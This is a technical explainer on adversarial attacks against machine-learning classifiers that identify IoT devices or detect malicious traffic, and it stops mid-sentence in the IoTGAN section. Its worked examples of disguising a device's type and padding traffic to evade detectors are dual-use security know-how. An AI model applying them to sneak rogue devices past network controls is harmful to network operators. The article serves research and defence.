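# Adversarial Attacks on IoT Device Identification and Traffic Classifiers

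## How IoT devices are identified and how classifiers are misled

The Internet of Things (IoT) consists of networked devices such as cameras, plugs, thermostats, sensors and meters, most of which perform a few fixed tasks. Many networks use machine learning to determine which of these devices are present and whether each is behaving as it should. A classifier is a program that learns from examples to assign a label, such as "camera", "unit 17" or "malicious", based on measurements of a device's traffic, radio signal, hardware timing or sensor readings. An adversarial attack makes the label wrong by deliberately changing those measurements or the examples from which the classifier learns.

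The idea of misleading a classifier is older than the IoT. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces attacks on spam filters to 2004 and an effective general method against neural networks to 2013. Most later research dealt with images, where the attacker changes pixels by amounts too small to see. With networked devices, the altered signal must still serve its original purpose, and the sender may be a constrained device, one with very little processing power, memory, battery or bandwidth.

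### Why networks identify devices

About 12.2 billion IoT devices were connected at the beginning of 2022, according to Pashamokhtari's doctoral thesis, *Managing Networked IoT Assets Using Practical and Scalable Traffic Inference* (2023). *A Comprehensive Survey on Smart Home IoT Fingerprinting* (Baena, Yang and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates of more than 40 billion by 2030. Many come from manufacturers with low security standards, and some still have default passwords that anyone can look up. Because the devices have so little built-in protection, the network operator has to protect them, which first requires knowing what is connected.

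To build an inventory of their assets, industrial operators can follow *Asset Inventory Guidance for Owners and Operators* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued with eight other US and foreign agencies. An inventory lets operators rank vulnerabilities, notice unauthorised devices and divide a network into segments, according to CISA's *Helping OT Organizations Establish Defensible Architecture and More Resilient Operations* (OT, or operational technology, is the equipment that runs industrial plant).

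Access rules also depend on knowing what a device is. *IoTGAN* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a military base whose network should stop surveillance cameras from sending video outside the base. The same rule would be useless or harmful for a weather station. When a manufacturer announces a flaw in one model, an administrator who knows which devices are that model can isolate them before someone exploits the flaw.

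The obvious way to recognise a device is to read its address. A Wi-Fi or Ethernet interface has a media access control (MAC) address, usually 48 bits long. *State of Affairs for Randomized and Changing Media Access Control (MAC) Addresses* (Zúñiga, Bernardos and Andersdotter, 2025) describes the traditional scheme, in which the first 24 bits identify the manufacturer and the other 24 identify the individual interface. Even a genuine address therefore doesn't show what type of device it belongs to, since the same company may sell both cameras and plugs. Anyone within radio range can also read the address, and a device's operating system can replace it, so an impostor needs only to listen for the address of an approved camera and adopt it. Hou and colleagues note that attackers also forge other identifiers.

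Legitimate devices also change their MAC addresses. Mobile operating systems now use random addresses by default to make people harder to track, and under some policies a device takes a new address on each network, at each restart or after a set period. Henry and Lee warn in *Randomized and Changing Media Access Control (MAC) Addresses* that this can break the records a network keeps about its devices.

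Cryptographic authentication can identify devices with provable guarantees, but Feng and Sehatbakhsh (2025) argue in *To See or Not to See* that it requires power and storage that constrained devices often lack. A valid key also doesn't show that the device holding it is free of malware. These limits explain the interest in fingerprints, which are sets of measured traits that let a network recognise a device whatever address it gives.

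### From signal to decision

Suppose that an indoor camera joins an office network. The office gateway records the camera's packets, which are the raw data for identifying it. Encryption hides the packets' contents, but their sizes, times and most of their headers remain visible. Software at the gateway groups the packets into flows. The packets in a flow share the same source and destination addresses, the same two port numbers and the same protocol.

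The software computes three numbers from one minute of this traffic. The camera has sent 1,500 packets, with a mean size of 900 bytes and a mean interval of 40 milliseconds. A real system would add other features. Hou and colleagues list those that published classifiers use most, including port numbers, the domain names a device contacts, how often it requests a service and how long it sleeps between bursts. The software then scales each number to lie between 0 and 1. The scaled list is the feature vector $x$, a point in a space with one dimension per feature.

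The classifier turns the vector into scores, say 0.67 for "camera" and 0.33 for "plug". Nearest-neighbour methods, support vector machines, random forests and neural networks are all common classifiers. The network uses the highest score, so it treats the new device as a camera, lets it reach the video recorder and blocks its other connections. Feng and Sehatbakhsh describe the same sequence for every kind of fingerprint: signal, preprocessing, classifier and decision, with an optional detector of forged inputs before or after the classifier. The attacker normally controls only the signal and has to predict how the later steps will process it.

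Misbehaviour detection has the same structure but different labels. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of IoT Intrusion Detection via SHAP-Based Attribution Fingerprinting* (2025) models the detector as a function that maps a feature vector to 0 for benign traffic or 1 for malicious traffic. It assumes a network of 105 devices.

The choice of features depends partly on how much computation they require. Pashamokhtari points out that features from the contents of individual packets take more computation than summaries of whole flows. An internet provider that measures traffic beyond a home router cannot see the individual devices' addresses. An outsider may therefore find it hard to guess which features a given classifier uses.

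### Four sources of fingerprints

Traffic is the most accessible source, and it works because IoT devices behave repetitively. A smart plug contacts the same few servers in much the same way every day, whereas a laptop's traffic depends on what its user is doing. Hou and colleagues cite traffic classifiers with accuracies from 95 per cent, on more than 20 types of device, to 99 per cent. Those figures deserve some caution, because Feng and Sehatbakhsh found that studies of network fingerprints generally cover tens of devices and that most ignore the possibility of an adversary.

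A device's radio waveform can also help identify it. Small imperfections in a transmitter's components shift its frequency slightly and distort its signal in a characteristic way. A receiver can record these traits without decoding any message. It stores them as I/Q samples, which are pairs of numbers that describe the strength and phase of the wave at each instant.

Two boards of the same model also run the same task at slightly different speeds, because manufacturing leaves small differences in the crystals that drive their clocks. *Adversarial attacks and defenses on ML- and hardware-based IoT device fingerprinting* (Sánchez Sánchez, Huertas Celdrán and colleagues, 2022) describes earlier work that compared the cycle counters of the main and graphics processors in 25 Raspberry Pi single-board computers. The classifier recognised the right board about 92 per cent of the time. Processors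 and memory chips also emit faint electromagnetic signals that differ from unit to unit, though most methods that use these signals need a probe close to the chip.

Sensor readings are the fourth source. An accelerometer's small calibration errors can identify the device that contains it, and its readings can identify the person who carries it. Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues mention classifiers that recognise users from motion sensors. A classifier may also use sensor readings to determine whether a meter or a machine is working normally.

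These sources suit different tasks. Device-type identification determines the kind or model of a device. Traffic is usually enough for this, because all cameras of one model run the same software and contact the same servers. Individual device identification must distinguish units even of the same model. Because those units run the same software, the classifier needs traces of the hardware in the waveform or timing. Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues argue that individual identification offers the best security guarantees. An attacker can pass a type check by buying a camera of an approved model, without altering any packets.

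### Who wants a wrong answer

One kind of attacker wants to get a rogue device, such as an unapproved gadget or a hidden microphone, onto a network by having it identified as a permitted type or a known unit. Hou and colleagues base their attack on the observation that a device wholly or partly controls the traffic from which its features are extracted. The attacker might also record a legitimate device's fingerprint and present it from another device.

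When malware takes over an approved camera, the camera's identity is already genuine, so only its behavior needs to be hidden. The camera may be scanning for other devices to infect or helping to flood a website, but its traffic must still look like that of a normal camera. Baena and colleagues cite a rise in the number of IoT devices taking part in such floods, from about 200,000 to nearly 1 million within one year.

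A device's owner may also want to mislead a classifier. An eavesdropper outside a house can use the same classifiers to learn which devices it contains and, from their activity, when its occupants sleep or go out. The owner can hide these traffic patterns by padding packets to a uniform size, injecting dummy packets or delaying real ones. This is still an attack on a classifier, but it protects the household's privacy. Researchers have paid it much less attention than identification. Baena and colleagues collected 531 papers on detecting fingerprints and 38 on preventing that detection.

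### The vocabulary of attacks

An evasion attack alters the inputs to a trained classifier without changing the classifier. The alteration is called a perturbation, and an input that gets the wrong label because of it is called an adversarial example. A poisoning attack corrupts the data the classifier learns from. If a camera already carries malware during the week when a network records "normal" traffic, the classifier may learn to permanently accept the malware's traffic as normal.

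An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it gives the wrong label the attacker chose. An untargeted attack is enough for a householder who wants to keep an eavesdropper from recognising a medical device. A rogue device that will be admitted only if it is classified as a printer needs a targeted attack, which is usually harder. When the only labels are "benign" and "malicious", the two kinds of attack are the same, because each input has only one wrong label.

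Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the classifier, including, by NIST's definition, its training data. This is seldom realistic, but it shows the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker does not know how the classifier works and can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, and for IoT classifiers it matters a good deal whether that includes the list of features.

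*A Holistic Review of Machine Learning Adversarial Attacks in IoT Networks* distinguishes two ways to attack a model without knowing its internals. In a query-based attack, the attacker repeatedly sends inputs to the target and adjusts the perturbation based on the outputs, which may be full scores or only labels. In a transfer-based attack, the attacker develops the perturbation on a surrogate model, a copy or imitation of the target whose internals the attacker knows, and then uses it on the target.

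Hou and colleagues build their surrogate from overheard traffic and the labels that the network's administrator assigns to it. They call the setting black-box, which it is in the usual sense. But the assumption is demanding, because an administrator has no reason to let strangers see the labels, even if the radio traffic itself is easy to overhear.

Transfer is the success of a perturbation, made for one classifier, against another. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, measure it by a count. If $f$ is the surrogate, $f'$ the target, $X$ a set of typical inputs and $\delta_x$ the perturbation that misleads $f$ on input $x$, then

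$$\Omega_X(f,f') = \left|\{x \in X : f'(x) \neq f'(x+\delta_x)\}\right|$$

is the number of inputs on which the target changes its answer as well. Dividing by the size of $X$ gives a rate.

The attack success rate is the share of altered inputs that get the answer the attacker wanted. Some studies report this rate and others report the fall in accuracy, which is a different measure. Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 inputs correctly before an untargeted attack and 30 afterwards, and the 10 it had wrong stay wrong. Its accuracy has fallen by 60 percentage points. The success rate is 70 per cent over all 100 altered inputs and 67 per cent over the 90 that were labelled correctly before the attack.

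### Following the gradient

A white-box attacker uses calculus to find a perturbation. Training a neural network adjusts its parameters $\theta$ to reduce a loss $L(\theta,x,y)$, which is large when the network gives the true label $y$ a low score on input $x$. The attacker instead keeps $\theta$ fixed and changes $x$ to increase the loss. Each component of the gradient $\nabla_x L$ is the rate at which the loss rises as the corresponding feature increases.

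The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, moves every feature by the same amount $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\right)$$

For a targeted attack, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, give the version with a minus sign, which lowers the loss for the chosen wrong label $c$:

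$$x' = x - \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,c)\right)$$

As an example, let $x_1$ be the office camera's mean packet size divided by 1,500 bytes and $x_2$ its mean interval divided by 100 milliseconds, so that $x = (0.6,\ 0.4)$. The classifier is a logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers. It computes $z = 4x_1 - 3x_2 - 0.5$ and gives "camera" the probability $1/(1+e^{-z})$. Here $z = 0.7$ and the probability is 0.67, so it classifies the device as a camera.

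The usual loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the true label, and its gradient here is $-(1-0.67)\times(4,\ -3)$, or about $(-1.33,\ 1.00)$. The signs are $(-1,\ +1)$, so the attack makes packets smaller and gaps longer. With $\varepsilon = 0.15$, the new vector is $x' = (0.45,\ 0.55)$. Now $z = 1.8 - 1.65 - 0.5 = -0.35$, the probability of "camera" drops to 0.41, and the classifier labels the device a "plug". The mean packet has shrunk from 900 to 675 bytes and the mean gap has grown from 40 to 55 milliseconds. A camera sending at that rate delivers little more than half as much data as before.

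The score fell by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, $0.15 \times 7 = 1.05$. Goodfellow and colleagues use this sum to explain why images are so vulnerable. Each feature adds a small contribution, so with thousands of pixels a tiny $\varepsilon$ is enough to mislead the classifier. A traffic vector may have only a few dozen entries, so each may need to change noticeably more.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, use, step $k$ is

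$$x^{k+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^k + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^k,y)\right)\right)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $S$ the set of perturbations the attacker may use. The projection $\Pi$ moves any point that has strayed outside the permitted region back to the nearest point inside it.

With $\alpha = 0.1$ and the same limit of 0.15 on the change to each feature, the first PGD step moves the camera to $(0.5,\ 0.5)$, where $z = 0$ and the classifier gives both classes equal probability. The second step would reach $(0.4,\ 0.6)$, which exceeds the limit, so the projection returns it to $(0.45,\ 0.55)$. FGSM gives the same result because the gradient of a logistic regression points the same way everywhere, so one step in that direction is already the best possible. In a neural network the direction changes along the way, and PGD can follow these changes, whereas FGSM takes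 only one step. Mądry and colleagues also restart the search from random points within the permitted region, in case one starting point leads to a poor result.

IoT work differs most from the image literature in its choice of $S$. For images, $S$ represents changes that a person would overlook. Nobody looks at a traffic vector, so the limits come from what the device can send.

The same mathematics gives the most common defence. Adversarial training generates altered inputs during training and teaches the classifier their correct labels.

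### Why decision trees have no gradient

Many IoT classifiers are decision trees or collections of them, and FGSM and PGD do not work on these. A tree compares one feature at a time with a threshold. A tree for the office network might classify a device as a camera if its mean packet size is above 800 bytes and its mean interval is below 50 milliseconds, and as a plug otherwise. The camera has a mean packet size of 900 bytes and a mean interval of 40 milliseconds, so reducing the packet size by one byte does not change the output. Because the output changes only at the thresholds, the gradient is undefined there and zero everywhere else. With a zero gradient, FGSM returns the input unchanged.

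Combining trees does not help the attacker's calculus. A random forest pools the answers of many trees, and boosted ensembles such as XGBoost add up their scores, but a sum of step functions is still a step function. *SHIELD-IDS* (2026), a proposal for a more robust intrusion detector, includes boosted trees in its ensemble partly for this reason. (The "gradient" in "gradient boosting" refers to how the trees learn from their errors. It offers no slope with respect to the input.)

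This rules out one family of algorithms but does not make trees hard to mislead. In the example, the attacker can keep the packet size unchanged and increase the mean interval from 40 to 51 milliseconds, and the tree's output becomes "plug". Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015) generalise this search in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*. They look for the altered input $x'$ that changes the classifier's output with the smallest distance $d(x,x')$ from the original, measured as the number of features altered, the total change or the largest single change. They represent each threshold test as a variable with the value 0 or 1, add constraints that keep the tests consistent with one another, and use a standard optimisation program to find the smallest change that works. The problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, but they report acceptable running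 times on the common models they tried.

That approach requires full knowledge of the trees. Without it, an attacker can train a surrogate model that does have a gradient and hope that inputs that fool the surrogate also fool the target, or can search for such inputs by querying the target directly. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) uses queries to attack random forests and XGBoost. One of its methods, Square Attack, tries random changes and keeps those that move the target's score in the direction the attacker wants.

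Such searches are slow on a live network because each query requires sending real traffic for a period of time. If the gateway computes one feature vector a minute, a thousand queries take almost seventeen hours. An administrator who blocks the device after a few minutes of suspicious traffic would end the search long before then.

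## Turning changed features into traffic a device can send

The FGSM attack on the office camera produced the feature vector (0.45, 0.55), which stands for a mean packet size of 675 bytes and a mean interval of 55 milliseconds. The camera can't send this vector directly, because the gateway computes it from the camera's packets. To carry out the attack, the attacker has to find a minute of traffic that has both averages and still delivers the video.

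Suppose malware on the camera tries to do this by adding 60-byte packets, about the smallest that Ethernet carries. The camera sends 1,500 packets a minute, and 549 extra ones bring the mean size down to 675 bytes. But the camera now sends 2,049 packets a minute, so the mean interval falls to 29 milliseconds, when the attack required it to rise to 55. The score becomes $z = 1.80 - 0.88 - 0.50 = 0.42$, and the classifier still gives "camera" a probability of 0.60, so the attack that worked on the feature vector fails when the malware carries it out by adding packets.

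The malware can still succeed if it keeps adding packets. With $n$ packets in the minute, the score is $z = 1560/n - 0.34$, which falls below zero at 4,589 packets. That is about three times the original number of packets but only 14 per cent more data, because the extra packets are small. The mean size is then 335 bytes and the mean interval 13 milliseconds, far from the point that the gradient led to.

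### From packets to features and back

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) formulates this difficulty in general terms. Its experiments use Android malware, but the definitions also apply to traffic. The problem space $\mathcal{Z}$ consists of real objects, here sequences of packets. A feature mapping $\varphi$ turns each object $z$ into a vector $x = \varphi(z)$ in the feature space. FGSM and PGD work in the feature space and return $x + \delta$. The attacker must then find a real object $z'$ for which $\varphi(z') = x + \delta$, which is the inverse feature-mapping problem.

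The mapping from traffic to features is usually impossible to reverse, for two reasons. First, many different minutes of traffic can have the same mean packet size, such as 675 bytes, so the attacker can choose among them. Second, some feature vectors match no traffic at all. For example, an algorithm that treats mean and maximum packet size as independent numbers can easily produce a mean larger than the maximum, which is impossible in real traffic. When an attacker alters real traffic to change one feature, others change too, and Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features.

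This problem rarely arises with images, because the classifier's input is the pixels themselves. Any change to the vector is a change to the picture, provided each value stays between 0 and 255. Grini, Taheri and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks*, note that making changes too small to see, the usual aim with images, is irrelevant to network data. A camera can double its packet count without any visible sign. But raising the protocol number in a packet's header from 6, which means TCP, to 7 leaves the server with a packet it can't use, even though the numerical change is tiny.

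### What a device can change

Header fields are the least flexible. A flow uses either TCP or UDP, the two main transport protocols, but a classifier may store that choice as two numbers, 1 and 0. FGSM might change them to 0.9 and 0.1, which match no real flow. Rounding fixes this, but the choice of protocol also restricts other fields. In the rules that Grini and colleagues apply, a remote login can run over TCP but not UDP. IoT protocols add their own rules. *Uncovering and Understanding FPR Manipulation Attack in Industrial IoT Networks* (2026) warns that the usual perturbation methods are likely to break those of MQTT, a lightweight messaging protocol.

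Packet sizes and times are easier to change, but mostly they can only be increased. *NetGuise* (Wu, Divakaran and Gurusamy, 2026) lets the attacker pad and delay packets, but not shrink them or send them before they arrive. Shrinking a payload can change how the transport protocol behaves, which can expose the attack. FGSM does not account for this limit, because it treats decreasing a feature as being as easy as increasing it.

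A sender that creates its own traffic has more freedom than one that reshapes someone else's. *Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation* (Debicha, Kenaza and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who creates the malicious traffic and can therefore also withhold a packet or compress its contents. The paper sorts the features of an IoT flow by how much control this attacker has. The attacker can directly change the duration, packets sent and bytes sent. Totals and rates depend on those features, so stretching the gap between packets from 1 second to 1.1 seconds necessarily lengthens the flow and lowers its packet rate. The paper treats the protocol, the port numbers, and the packets and bytes received from the other end as fixed.

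That last group can still change indirectly. A server normally acknowledges extra TCP data, so adding packets in one direction tends to produce packets in the other. The attacker has little control over the number of these replies.

The device also has to keep working. A camera that waits 55 milliseconds between packets instead of 40 needs 82.5 seconds to send each minute of video, so it falls further behind the longer it runs. Padding needs a receiver that can remove it. Wu and colleagues assume a cooperating relay at the far end of the connection, but the owner of a smart plug has no such arrangement with the manufacturer's server. A rogue device that disguises its type, as in the attack by Hou and colleagues, must still do the job it was planted to do. In *Adversarial Attacks Against IoT Identification Systems*, Kotak and Elovici reject the conventional methods from computer vision because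 those methods interfere with the devices' meaningful communication.

Pierazzi and colleagues also require that an altered object look plausible and survive any processing that comes before the classifier. For traffic, plausibility mostly means following simple rules. A temperature sensor that suddenly sends 1,400-byte packets could set off an alarm that uses no machine learning. Processing can undo an attack, for instance if a gateway drops malformed packets before it computes features.

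Finally, malware on a live camera has to decide whether to pad each packet without knowing what will follow, whereas an algorithm working on a recording can look at all of the packets first. Wu and colleagues measured the difference in a test on censorship evasion, where the aim was to make a blocked application look like a permitted one. Their method succeeded about 82 per cent of the time on each of two datasets when it was given the whole opening sequence of packets in advance, but 33 per cent of the time on one and 6 per cent on the other when it was given only past packets. The test did not use traffic from IoT devices, which is repetitive and might make the next packet easier to predict.

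### What it takes to move one average

A small calculation shows how the side effects arise. A sensor sends 100 packets in a minute, each of 90 bytes, or 9,000 bytes in all. An attacker wants to change the mean packet size by adding packets and can't touch the originals. To move the mean of $n$ packets from $m$ to $m'$ with extra packets of size $s$, the number required is

$$k = \frac{n\,(m' - m)}{s - m'}$$

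Raising the mean to 200 bytes with packets of 1,400 bytes gives $k = 100 \times 110 / 1200 = 9.2$. Nine packets would raise the mean only to 198 bytes, so the attacker sends ten, which raises it to 209. Total bytes increase from 9,000 to 23,000.

Lowering the mean to 80 bytes with packets of 60 bytes gives $k = 100 \times (-10)/(-20) = 50$, so a change of only 10 bytes requires the sensor to send 50% more packets. The number of extra packets rises steeply for lower targets, reaching 2,900 for a mean of 61 bytes. Adding 60-byte packets can never bring the mean to 60 or below, because the original 90-byte packets keep the average above 60.

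An attacker who controls the sensor's software can also raise the mean by padding packets. Adding 110 bytes to each packet brings the mean to exactly 200. The table compares the three changes, with the mean interval calculated as one minute divided by the number of packets.

| Feature | Original traffic | 10 extra packets of 1,400 bytes | 50 extra packets of 60 bytes | 110 bytes of padding on every packet |
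|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean packet size (bytes) | 90 | 209 | 80 | 200 |
| Packets per minute | 100 | 110 | 150 | 100 |
| Total bytes | 9,000 | 23,000 | 12,000 | 20,000 |
| Mean interval (milliseconds) | 600 | 545 | 400 | 600 |
| Standard deviation of size (bytes) | 0 | 377 | 14 | 0 |
| Smallest packet (bytes) | 90 | 90 | 60 | 200 |
| Largest packet (bytes) | 90 | 1,400 | 90 | 200 |

Adding ten large packets barely changes the packet count, but it removes the sensor's most distinctive trait, the uniform size of its packets. If the attacker adds 300-byte packets instead, the standard deviation rises only to 105 bytes, but reaching a mean of 200 bytes takes 110 extra packets and raises the total to 42,000 bytes. Padding has the fewest side effects here, though it can't lower the mean.

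Whether the side effects matter depends on which features the classifier uses and how it weighs them. They may even help, for example if the target is a device that sends packets of very uneven size. But the attacker can't choose the mean, the total and the count independently. Suppose FGSM raises the sensor's mean packet size by 10 per cent to 99 bytes, raises its packet count to 110 and lowers its total to 8,100 bytes. A minute with 110 packets and 8,100 bytes has a mean of 74 bytes, so no traffic can match that vector.

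### How often attacks produce impossible traffic

Vectors like that one are common in experiments. In *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, Sheatsley (2021) learned the constraints between features from network intrusion and phishing data, then checked whether adversarial examples from leading attack algorithms satisfied them. Up to 82 per cent of the examples violated at least one constraint. Enforcing the constraints raised the models' accuracy under attack by up to 34 per cent.

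Grini and colleagues found nearly the same maximum, 80.3 per cent, with seven attack methods on a neural network. FGSM and PGD did badly because they alter every feature, including those that have to stay at 0 or 1. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which changes only a few influential features, was the most practical. Filtering out the invalid examples reduced the harm to the classifier, on the paper's own measure of severity, by between 52 and almost 100 per cent for most attacks. The data came from NSL-KDD, a revised version of a 1999 benchmark of ordinary network connections, although Grini and colleagues present the result as a finding about the IoT.

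The constraints do not necessarily protect classifiers. The filter discards an invalid example without looking for a valid one nearby, so the figures mostly describe attacks that ignored the constraints. Attacks that search within the constraints can succeed far more often. In *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (2020), a version of JSMA adapted to obey the constraints still had a 100 per cent success rate on most of the inputs attempted. A second method reached 100 per cent with a single reusable perturbation that altered about 4 per cent of the features. Network intrusion data was fragile because it had few features and skewed distributions, so a small number of changes was enough.

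Even these constraints apply only to feature vectors, so satisfying them is necessary but does not guarantee that a device can send the corresponding traffic. *Towards Adversarial Realism and Robust Learning for IoT Intrusion Detection and Classification* (2023) gives the typical rule that the shortest interval between packets must not exceed the longest. A vector can satisfy this rule and still describe impossible traffic, such as 110 packets sent one second apart within one minute. Traffic that a device can send may also be useless to the attacker. For example, a flood of requests slowed to match a camera's timing no longer overwhelms its target.

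Jin and Apostolaki apply a stricter test in *Robustifying ML-powered Network Classifiers with PANTS*, starting from the packets and looking for inputs that mislead a traffic classifier and that an attacker could produce. PANTS combines a gradient-guided search with a solver, a program that finds values satisfying a list of logical and arithmetical conditions. Jin and Apostolaki report that research-grade classifiers were 70.33 per cent vulnerable to the inputs it generated. Wu and colleagues object that the method needs full knowledge of the classifier and that the solver often finds no solution when network delays vary realistically. The classifiers were also not specific to IoT devices. Still, the result suggests that the problem is not entirely an artefact of feature vectors that no real traffic could produce.

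*Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026), which studies detectors in industrial IoT networks, claims that success rates in feature space systematically overestimate those an attacker can achieve with real traffic. This must be true when both attacks face the same limit on the size of the change, because the changes a device can send are then a subset of all the changes allowed. Real traffic has no such limit, however. The workable attack on the office camera moved the scaled packet size from 0.60 to 0.22, a change of 0.38, while the FGSM attack was limited to 0.15.

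### A fall in accuracy on device identification

This affects how to read an early result on IoT device identification. In *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Based IoT Device Identification Systems* (2021), Namvar, Thapa and colleagues attacked classifiers that recognise devices from network traffic. They used three untargeted methods: FGSM, JSMA and the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats FGSM in small steps. According to Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues, the classifiers' accuracy fell from above 90 per cent to between 55 and 75 per cent.

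If a classifier starts at exactly 90 per cent accuracy and its existing errors remain errors, the fall means the attack made 17 to 39 per cent of its correct answers wrong. That is a serious loss for a network that uses the labels to decide which devices to admit, though milder than the near-total failures common with image classifiers.

The standard forms of the three methods don't ensure that a device could have sent traffic that produces those vectors. FGSM and BIM will shorten an interval as readily as they lengthen it, and they will change a total without changing the mean that depends on it. JSMA alters fewer features, so contradictions are less likely, but it doesn't check for them either. The drop in accuracy is good evidence that the classifiers were sensitive to small changes in their inputs, but weak evidence that a plug or a camera could have exploited this. The device would have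 to send packets that reproduce the altered features, and a gateway would have to compute the same vector from them.

A later paper, *Discretization-Based Ensemble Model for Robust Learning in IoT* (Namvar, Thapa and Kanhere, 2024), proposes a defence that combines several models with discretisation, which replaces exact values with ranges. If a classifier records only that the mean packet size is between 50 and 100 bytes, it cannot distinguish 90 from 80, so the sensor's 50 extra packets have no effect through that feature. Moving the mean into another range would generally take more traffic, though a value already close to a boundary gets little protection.

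### Training against feasible changes only

Ordinary adversarial training has the same weakness as the attacks it imitates. If most of the altered examples are impossible, the classifier spends much of its training on inputs it will never receive. Li and Zhang (2026), in *Security Analysis of IoT Traffic Classification Systems Under Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks*, therefore restrict the training examples to changes that are both small and valid:

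$$\Delta(x) = \{\delta : \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon \ \text{ and } \ C(x,\delta) = 1\}$$

The first condition limits the size of the perturbation $\delta$ to $\varepsilon$. In the second, $C$ is a test that equals 1 when the altered vector respects the protocol and the device's normal behaviour. With the same symbols as for FGSM, and $f_\theta(x)$ for the classifier's scores, training then solves

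$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\left[L(\theta,x,y) + \lambda \max_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\right] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\|\nabla_x f_\theta(x)\|_2^2\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over the training data. The first loss is computed on unaltered traffic and keeps the classifier accurate when nobody is attacking. The second is the loss on the worst permitted change. The inner maximisation simulates an attack by running five steps of PGD on each example to find that change, and the outer minimisation adjusts the parameters $\theta$ so that even this change does little harm. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the attacked traffic counts relative to the normal traffic. The last term, with weight $\beta$, penalises scores that change steeply with the features, so that a small step in any direction has less effect.

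The formula omits two additions. During training, a further penalty keeps the classifier's internal representation of an altered example close to that of benign traffic. When the classifier is in use, a separate check rejects inputs that lie far from the patterns of known devices. This check caught 92.1 per cent of adversarial traffic and wrongly rejected 3.8 per cent of benign traffic.

The main data came from CICIoT2023, a collection of traffic from real IoT devices. Li and Zhang divided the traffic into five-second windows and used 85,000 samples in five classes: sensors, smart lights, cameras, firmware updates and malicious traffic. No physical device appeared in both the training and test data. The test attack was ten-step PGD under the same constraints.

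| Training | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy at ε = 0.05 | Accuracy at ε = 0.10 | Untargeted success at ε = 0.05 | Untargeted success at ε = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 95.1% | 48.3% | 29.4% | 61.2% | 79.5% |
| Unconstrained adversarial training | 93.8% | 69.4% | 52.1% | 37.6% | 55.4% |
| Constraint-aware training | 94.2% | 81.3% | 70.6% | 17.8% | 28.3% |

Targeted attacks that tried to pass malicious traffic off as benign succeeded 67.9 per cent of the time with no defence, 41.6 per cent with unconstrained training and 14.3 per cent with constraint-aware training. On these figures, the constraints make training much more effective against these attacks and barely reduce ordinary accuracy.

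The paper's figures are inconsistent, however. The proposed model's accuracy at $\varepsilon = 0.10$ is 70.6 per cent in the first comparison but 90.6 per cent in a second, and both figures appear in the abstract. Standard adversarial training reaches 84.3 per cent at that setting in the second comparison, which cuts the new method's advantage from 18.5 percentage points to 6.3. The first set of results has another problem, because accuracy and attack success rate with no defence add up to about 109 per cent. They can't total more than 100 if they count the same inputs, since an untargeted attack succeeds only when the classifier's answer is wrong.

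The comparison also favours the new method because Li and Zhang trained their classifier against the same constraints they used in the test, while the rival classifier was prepared for a different attack. An attacker working under other constraints might do better against either classifier. The paper reports a success rate of 51.6 per cent against a random forest, but doesn't explain how PGD, which needs a gradient, was applied to a model that has none.

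Li and Zhang describe the function $C$ as enforcing valid packet sizes, headers and timing, but they don't list its rules, so a reader can't tell whether it would reject a vector whose total and mean are inconsistent. The attacks alter feature vectors, and no device sends the resulting packets.

The limit $\varepsilon$, which comes from work on images, is also doubtful. Li and Zhang express most features in standard deviations, so if the limit applies to each feature separately, $\varepsilon = 0.10$ allows a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation. An attacker who adds packets may change the packet count by many times that amount while barely changing the mean packet size. Pierazzi and colleagues found that a maximum perturbation in feature space is less relevant once an attacker works with real objects. The camera that passed as a plug by tripling its packet count would exceed such a limit,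 and training on small changes gives no assurance against this attack.

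## Disguising a device's type by altering its traffic

The surveillance camera on the military base could evade the ban on sending video if the network identified it as a weather station. Hou and colleagues designed IoTGAN for this kind of disguise. It is named after generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one neural network generates samples, another learns to tell them from real ones, and both improve through the competition. IoTGAN follows this design loosely, with one neural network that alters the features of real traffic and another that acts as a surrogate model of the target classifier.

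### How IoTGAN learns a disguise

The attacker begins with overheard traffic and the administrator's labels for it. The attacker doesn't know which features the target classifier uses, so Hou and colleagues start with hundreds that are common in published classifiers.

The attacker then trains a surrogate to give the same answers as the target:

$$\hat{M} = \arg\min_{M} L\left(S,\ M(\mathcal{H})\right)$$

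Here $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of collected feature vectors, $S$ the labels the administrator's system assigned to them, and $L$ the loss, so $\hat{M}$ is the network whose outputs differ least from the target's. The surrogate is a neural network, so it has a gradient even when the target is a random forest.

Hundreds of features slow the surrogate down, so the attacker ranks them by weight and keeps only the top ones. To decide how many, Hou and colleagues compare each size of subset with the previous size, using a measure that simplifies to

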